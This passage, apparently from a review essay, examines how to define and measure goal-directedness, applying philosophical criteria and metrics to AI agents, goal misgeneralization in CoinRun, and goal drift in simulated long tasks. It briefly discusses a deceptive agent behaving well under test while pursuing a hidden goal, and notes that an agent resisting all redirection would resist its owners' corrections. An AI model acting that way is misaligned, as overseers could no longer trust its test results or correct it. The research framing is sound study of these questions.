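Flint has no independence condition, but his measure of retargetability separates the marble from the Watt governor at least as well. A system is retargetable if a tiny change to it would give it a different target. A small adjustment to a governor makes the engine hold a different speed, whereas moving a marble's resting place requires reshaping the bowl. The measure suits machines better than organisms. Flint points out that giving a tree leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in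 all its cells at once.

### When actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) list the cyberneticists Ashby and Wiener among their predecessors, but not Nagel. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be just the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

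Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.

If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse seeking cheese will start choosing left once it learns of the change. It will also switch to left if the experimenter instead leaves q unchanged and lowers p to 0.25, because choosing left then makes it more likely to end up on the right. From experiments like these, Kenton and colleagues can infer which variable is a decision and which outcome it serves.

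Each definition admits systems that the other excludes, because Nagel considers disturbances that push a system off course, whereas Kenton and colleagues consider changes in what the system's actions do. A torpedo is persistent and plastic because it steers back after a wave turns it. But if a mechanic crossed its rudder cables, each correction would turn it further from the ship, and it would not learn to steer the other way, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The mouse is an agent by their definition, but it does not meet Nagel's criteria because it makes a single move and cannot correct a slip.

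Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system itself would change its corrections if different ones were needed. The marble would not, so it fails their test without any independence condition. Nagel asked instead whether a law of nature fixes which correction goes with which disturbance.

They also conclude that a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is generally not an agent, because it no longer changes after training. They count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Similarly, they count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent. These conclusions are awkward for AI safety, since people mostly worry about the deployed system.

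Language models complicate the verdict because they can adapt without any change to their weights. If a command that used to copy files now deletes them, a coding agent can read the error message and stop using the command. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), which applies the definition of Kenton and colleagues to language models, says that they may also adapt for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. A change in behaviour is therefore evidence of a goal only if the goal would call for that change.

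Looser versions of persistence and plasticity are now common. In a call for research proposals, the Templeton Foundation describes goal-directedness as convergence on an outcome despite perturbations and varied starting conditions, and includes certain AI systems in the category. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, lists resilience and adaptation among the components of goal-directed behaviour. It describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari in which a system scores low for purpose if it is easy to redirect. The test concerns hostile redirection, but an agent that resisted all redirection would also resist its owners' corrections.

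### Whether behaviour settles the matter

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi at first defended a purely behavioural definition. He argued that people ask about goal-directedness because they want to know whether a system will be safe and useful, which depends only on what the system does. If two systems behaved identically but differed in goal-directedness, the concept would be useless for predicting safety or usefulness.

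A commenter on the same forum replied that this does not follow. A driver cares only about whether the car stops, but having working brakes is a fact about the car's parts, and a car may also stop because it has run out of fuel. Similarly, goal-directedness might be an internal cause of dangerous behaviour, but not the only cause.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi later clarified that what matters is the range of behaviours goal-directed systems can produce, but that researchers will probably need to know a system's structure to predict what it will do. A commenter objected that a deceptive system with a goal could behave in almost any way for a while. Shimi replied that the system must eventually pursue its goal to achieve it. That is true, but a safety test must produce a result before then.

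Shimi's later position seems right, and it fits Nagel's criteria. Persistence and plasticity concern everything a system would do over a range of circumstances, including when nobody is watching. A deceptive agent that behaves well during tests still persists toward its real goal. Its full range of behaviour would reveal this, but testers see only a sample. So goal-directedness could consist entirely in behaviour even if the best evidence for it comes from inside the system.

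Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, by behaviour or by mechanism. They mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well one can predict its decisions by assuming that it is optimising a given goal. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so the measure cannot distinguish a searching mouse from a wandering one. Goals also have endless variants, since a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only something to eat. And if two mice respond to each other's choices, the calculation soon becomes intractable.

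They argue against looking inside a system for its goals because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that searches for something yellow may be searching for cheese without any internal state that represents cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

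This experiment shows less than Rajcic and Søgaard think. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two groups of networks behaved differently, the difference was in the weights and the classifiers failed to find it. The problem of variants is more serious, because no finite set of tests can distinguish all of them. But it only makes the answer incomplete, since whether a mouse goes for cheddar when the experimenter has removed the brie is still an objective matter.

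Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in simulations for features such as persistence. They don't cite Nagel, but they cite Hill and colleagues, who start from his formulation.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, is more optimistic about examining a system's internals. It proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Such a test might resemble the example of Flint's robot. If researchers changed something stored in an agent, and the agent then pursued a new goal around new obstacles, they would have good evidence that they had found where its goal was stored.

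Failure to find a stored goal would be harder to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard report a study in which mice represented their progress through a task and did not need to represent the goal itself. A search for a stored goal might miss an AI agent that worked this way, even if the agent was very persistent. Nagel's criteria would still apply to it, because they do not require the agent to represent its goal.

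### The model or the whole agent

An AI agent consists of a model, a prompt with its instructions, often a memory, some tools, and a program that runs them all in a loop. It is not obvious which of these make up the goal-directed system. Anyone applying Nagel's independence condition has to decide, because the condition sets aside any balance that the system's own organisation creates.

Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint thinks such questions often have no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Kenton and colleagues' own method gives different answers at different levels of detail. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a component called the actor chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the reward. The method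 identifies these as two agents with different goals in a detailed description of the system, but finds only one agent in a coarser description that is equally accurate.

Philosophers have recently debated the related question of what someone is talking to when they talk to a language model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the literature tends to favour views of this kind, but defends two further candidates. One is the stretch of a conversation during which the model keeps a single persona. The other consists of all such stretches, across conversations, in which the same model has the same persona. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways of framing an AI self, including the weights, a single instance, and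 the whole system in its setting.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) translates statements about an agent's role or goal into conditions on the surrounding software, such as what the prompt, memory or a tool's output contains. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) allows that goals can be in external memory, the current context or the weights, and notes that a new model may use the same memory differently.

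Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that a language model is an autonomous agent, partly because it does not generate its own goals. However, a system can be goal-directed in Nagel's sense without generating its own goals, as in the case of a torpedo.

When applying Nagel's criteria, the system to assess is usually the model together with its prompt, memory and tools. A file of weights does nothing by itself, so it cannot recover from anything. A coding agent recovers from a failed test because its loop feeds the result back to the model, which then tries another change. If its developers replace the instructions, the same model will work toward a different goal. The prompt is like a thermostat's dial, which sets the target and is part of the thermostat even though it does not respond to the temperature.

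This answer can differ from the philosophers' answers about selves. On one version of the virtual-instance view that *This Is So Claude!* describes, replacing the model ends the instance even if the user's conversation continues. But if the new model reads the old instructions and notes and continues the task, the goal-directed system has survived, much as the regulation of water in the blood can continue after a kidney transplant.

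Under Nagel's criteria, it also doesn't matter whether several models share the work. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, discuss Jonathan Birch's argument that a character in a conversation cannot be a single continuous mind, because several models may help to produce it. They reject his conclusion, but even if he is right about minds, Nagel's criteria can apply to several parts working together, as the kidneys and the muscles do in his own example.

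Some goals may nevertheless belong to the model. If agents built from the same weights pursued the same unrequested outcome under many different prompts, with different memories and tools, the weights would be the likely source. Rewriting the prompt would then probably not remove the goal, and developers would have to retrain or replace the model. To find out where a goal comes from, they would have to change one part of the agent at a time and see whether the goal changed.

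## Measuring persistence and plasticity in organisms and AI agents

Nagel defined persistence and plasticity but gave no way to measure either. Lee and McShea devised a measure of each for things that move toward a goal, and tried both measures on bacteria and a person.

For persistence, they count moves. If an entity makes N moves and G of them bring it closer to the goal, its persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

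where R is the share of moves that would bring it closer by chance. An entity that always moves toward the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. On a line, half of all random moves go the right way, so R is 0.5. On a square grid, R depends on where the entity is. If the goal lies up and to the right, two of the four possible moves bring it closer and R is 0.5, but if the goal lies directly to the right, only one does and R is 0.25. Walls change R too, because they remove some of the possible moves.

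The formula does not include disturbances. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance just puts the entity somewhere else, so persistence is a tendency to move toward the goal from wherever the entity is. This makes persistence easy to measure, but an agent that replays a memorised route will score a perfect 1 until someone pushes it off that route. To measure persistence as Nagel meant it, an experimenter has to disturb the agent and count the moves that follow.

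To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea start the entity at various distances from the goal and find the median length of its path from each distance. They plot path length against starting distance and fit a straight line through the origin. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the line. An entity that always takes the shortest path has a slope of 1 and a Q of 1, and one whose paths are twice the shortest length has a Q of 0.5.

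Nagel asked only whether a system could reach its goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea's Q instead measures how direct the paths are, because even a random walker on a line or a flat surface will eventually reach any given point. But Q doesn't measure how many routes the entity could use. A rat that runs straight down its usual corridor to the food scores 1, even if it couldn't find another route when the corridor was closed.

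### A bacterium and a fingertip

The bacteria were *E. coli* in a narrow channel, with a chemical that attracts them concentrated at one end. *E. coli* swims straight, tumbles to a random direction, then swims straight again. Its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea took each bacterium's position along the channel every half second, which gave about 265,000 moves, and calculated P separately for each stretch of the channel. In most stretches about 52 per cent of the moves went up the gradient, so P was near 0.04. To measure plasticity, they drew arbitrary finish lines across the channel and compared the paths of the bacteria that crossed each one. Q was 0.714 for one line and 0.502 for another that was closer to the chemical's source.

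In the second demonstration, a person slid one finger along the lines of a grid on a metal plate, looking for a heat source hidden underneath. Lee and McShea ran this 40 times with the source in different places. P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 grid units, and Q was 0.176.

The person was therefore more persistent than the bacteria but less plastic. Lee and McShea decline to rank the two, because each score applies only to a particular entity in a particular setting. A person immersed in the bacteria's channel, for example, would be trying not to drown. A fair comparison would need two tasks that were alike in the ways that matter to each species, which would be hard to design.

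They conclude that goal-directedness in general comes in degrees. The person's persistence, for example, was between 0.39 and 0.48 within four units of the source, about as far as the heat could be felt, and mostly below 0.27 farther out. They also conclude that goal-directedness is composite, as intelligence may be, because an entity can have high persistence and low plasticity, or the reverse.

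The evidence that it is composite is weaker than it looks. A bacterium that makes 52 good moves and 48 bad ones of equal length gains only 4 moves in every 100, so it should swim about 25 times the distance to the finish line before crossing it. The measured paths were only 1.4 to 2 times the distance to the line. The likely reason is that Lee and McShea could use only bacteria that crossed the line while the camera was following them, and these had probably swum unusually straight. They acknowledge this selection but see no reason to think it biased the slope. The two measures nearly agree for the person, who finished every run. Of the person's 917 moves, 566 went toward the source, a net gain of 23 moves in every 100, which is close to the Q of 0.176.

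The measures can still give different results when moves differ in length. Lee and McShea imagine one person who zigzags toward a goal, getting slightly closer with nearly every step, and another who mostly dawdles but occasionally makes a long dash straight at it. The first has high persistence and low plasticity, while the second has low persistence and high plasticity.

### An invented agent on a grid

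In an invented example, an AI agent moves one square at a time on a grid with a marked goal. Its testers run it five times from 4 squares away, and it takes 4, 6, 6, 8 and 10 moves. They run it five more times from 8 squares away, and it takes 8, 10, 12, 16 and 20 moves. Of these 100 moves, 80 are toward the goal. If R averages 0.5, then P = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The median path is 6 moves from 4 squares away and 12 moves from 8 squares away, so the slope is 1.5 and Q = 1/1.5 = 0.67.

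The two scores are close because, on a grid like this, both mostly measure how directly the agent gets to the goal. Every move changes the distance to the goal by exactly one square, so to cover 60 squares in all, the agent had to make 60 more good moves than bad ones, which makes P 60/100. Q differs only because it uses medians, which give less weight to the slowest runs. To learn whether the agent can recover or find another route, the testers would have to move it mid-run or block its path.

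Both measures also assume that the goal is known, that it stays in one place outside the entity, and that there is a distance to it. The entity must respond the same way throughout, which rules out an agent that learns during the test. The measures do not apply to avoiding something, as when a rabbit runs from a fox. A good score doesn't prove that there is a goal, since a marble in a bowl would also score well, and Lee and McShea set no threshold.

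The distance can be non-physical. For example, Lee and McShea suggest that a heating system moves through a space of temperatures. For a coding agent, the obvious distance is the number of tests that still fail. But a programmer who replaces a bad module may break thirty tests before fixing forty, and the first step would count as a move away from the goal when calculating P.

### Running past the coin

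With trained agents, the riskiest of these assumptions is that the testers know the goal. The standard illustration is an older experiment with small networks, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. In those levels, the agents would have scored high on persistence toward the coin and exactly the same on persistence toward the right-hand end.

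When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They still dodged the enemies, so they had kept their skill. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Using the baseline agent's rate in place of R in the formula for P gives a score of only 0.08.

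"Reach the end of the level" was also the wrong description. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. It may have had only a preferred direction and no goal state. P can still be calculated for a direction, as it was for the bacteria and their arbitrary finish line, but Nagel's definitions require a state that the system tends toward.

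More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A tester can also use this kind of variation to identify a goal, much as artificial light showed what the plankton were following, but only if the tester thinks of the right thing to vary.

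### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

Another approach is to score many candidate goals and see which fits best. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They write each candidate goal as a utility function. For each level of success at that goal, from the worst possible to the best, they construct the behaviour that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible (entropy is a measure of randomness). They then find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system did. The goal's score is how much better that behaviour predicts the system's actions than random guessing does, measured in average log probability.

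Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. P would be 0.6 for the first mouse and 1 for the second.

Unlike P and Q, the measure does not require a distance to the goal, only a utility function that gives each outcome a value. It reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, whereas its P would be −1. For the same reason, agents score low on easy goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, even perfect agents scored lower for reaching it, because more ways of behaving would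 have succeeded. Enlarging the target would not change a perfect agent's P, which is 1 however easy the goal is.

The measure's main advantage is that it can search a whole family of utility functions when the goal is unknown. But it scores behaviour only in situations the system has met. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would predict the agent's moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit, as moving the coin did.

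### Language models on grids and with blocks

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the closest real counterpart to the invented grid agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, with varying amounts of wall, and measured the share of moves that lay on a shortest route. This share is G/N, with distance measured around the walls. It was 100 per cent on open grids and 66.6 per cent in mazes without loops. In such a maze, only one of the four moves from any square lies on the shortest route, so R is 0.25 and P is about 0.55.

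They also tested something close to plasticity by rotating and reflecting the grids and by swapping the start with the goal. These changes made no significant difference to the model's performance, but adding a useless key did. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, although there was no door to open. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in another game, where agents that needed keys to open chests kept collecting keys they could not use.

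Low persistence on these grids did not always mean weak pursuit of the goal. Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from pursuit by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

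(actual result − random result) / (best result its skills allow − random result)

which has the same form as P. The difference is that P compares an entity with a perfect one, whereas this score compares a model with itself at full effort. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1.

The tasks involved building towers from three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks and could measure the blocks as often as it liked with a ruler that was off by about 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was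 the whole task, and most fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

Two of the tests bear on persistence, although using one's full abilities is neither persistence nor plasticity. In one, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. The same two models still scored very high. In the other, a tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild mostly matched the models' other scores. All of these results concern the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might take too few measurements because it was pursuing that goal instead.

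### Drifting from the goal in long tasks

Persistence matters most in long tasks, where an agent may gradually stop pursuing the goal it received, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while the models received emails and news stories favouring a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. The researchers scored drift by how far the share of money going to stocks that served the assigned goal fell below its level in a run without this pressure.

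With profit as the goal and a plain instruction, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is complete drift. A more forceful instruction nearly eliminated the drift. But an agent can resist pressure simply by repeating its earlier purchases, so Arike and colleagues added a test in which the agent first had to pursue the other goal for a while and then switch back. This is closer to a test of plasticity, because the agent starts the second phase with a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

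In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through the pressure test. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after that weaker model had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 was reliable in every version of the experiment. In one version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but left the old money where it was. So a model that keeps to its goal when it starts a task itself may not reach that goal when it takes over from another agent. This matters because agents increasingly continue each other's work.

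Averages can also hide the worst failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to how full the model's memory of the conversation was. Slow drift is also hard to catch because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

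Drift is not always bad. Menon and colleagues also had models order the queue in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Messages urging the models to treat the sickest first, and the deaths of patients who waited, put pressure on them to drift. Most models held to their instructions, which counts as persistence, though most people would not want a hospital to follow that rule. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no agreed way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives.
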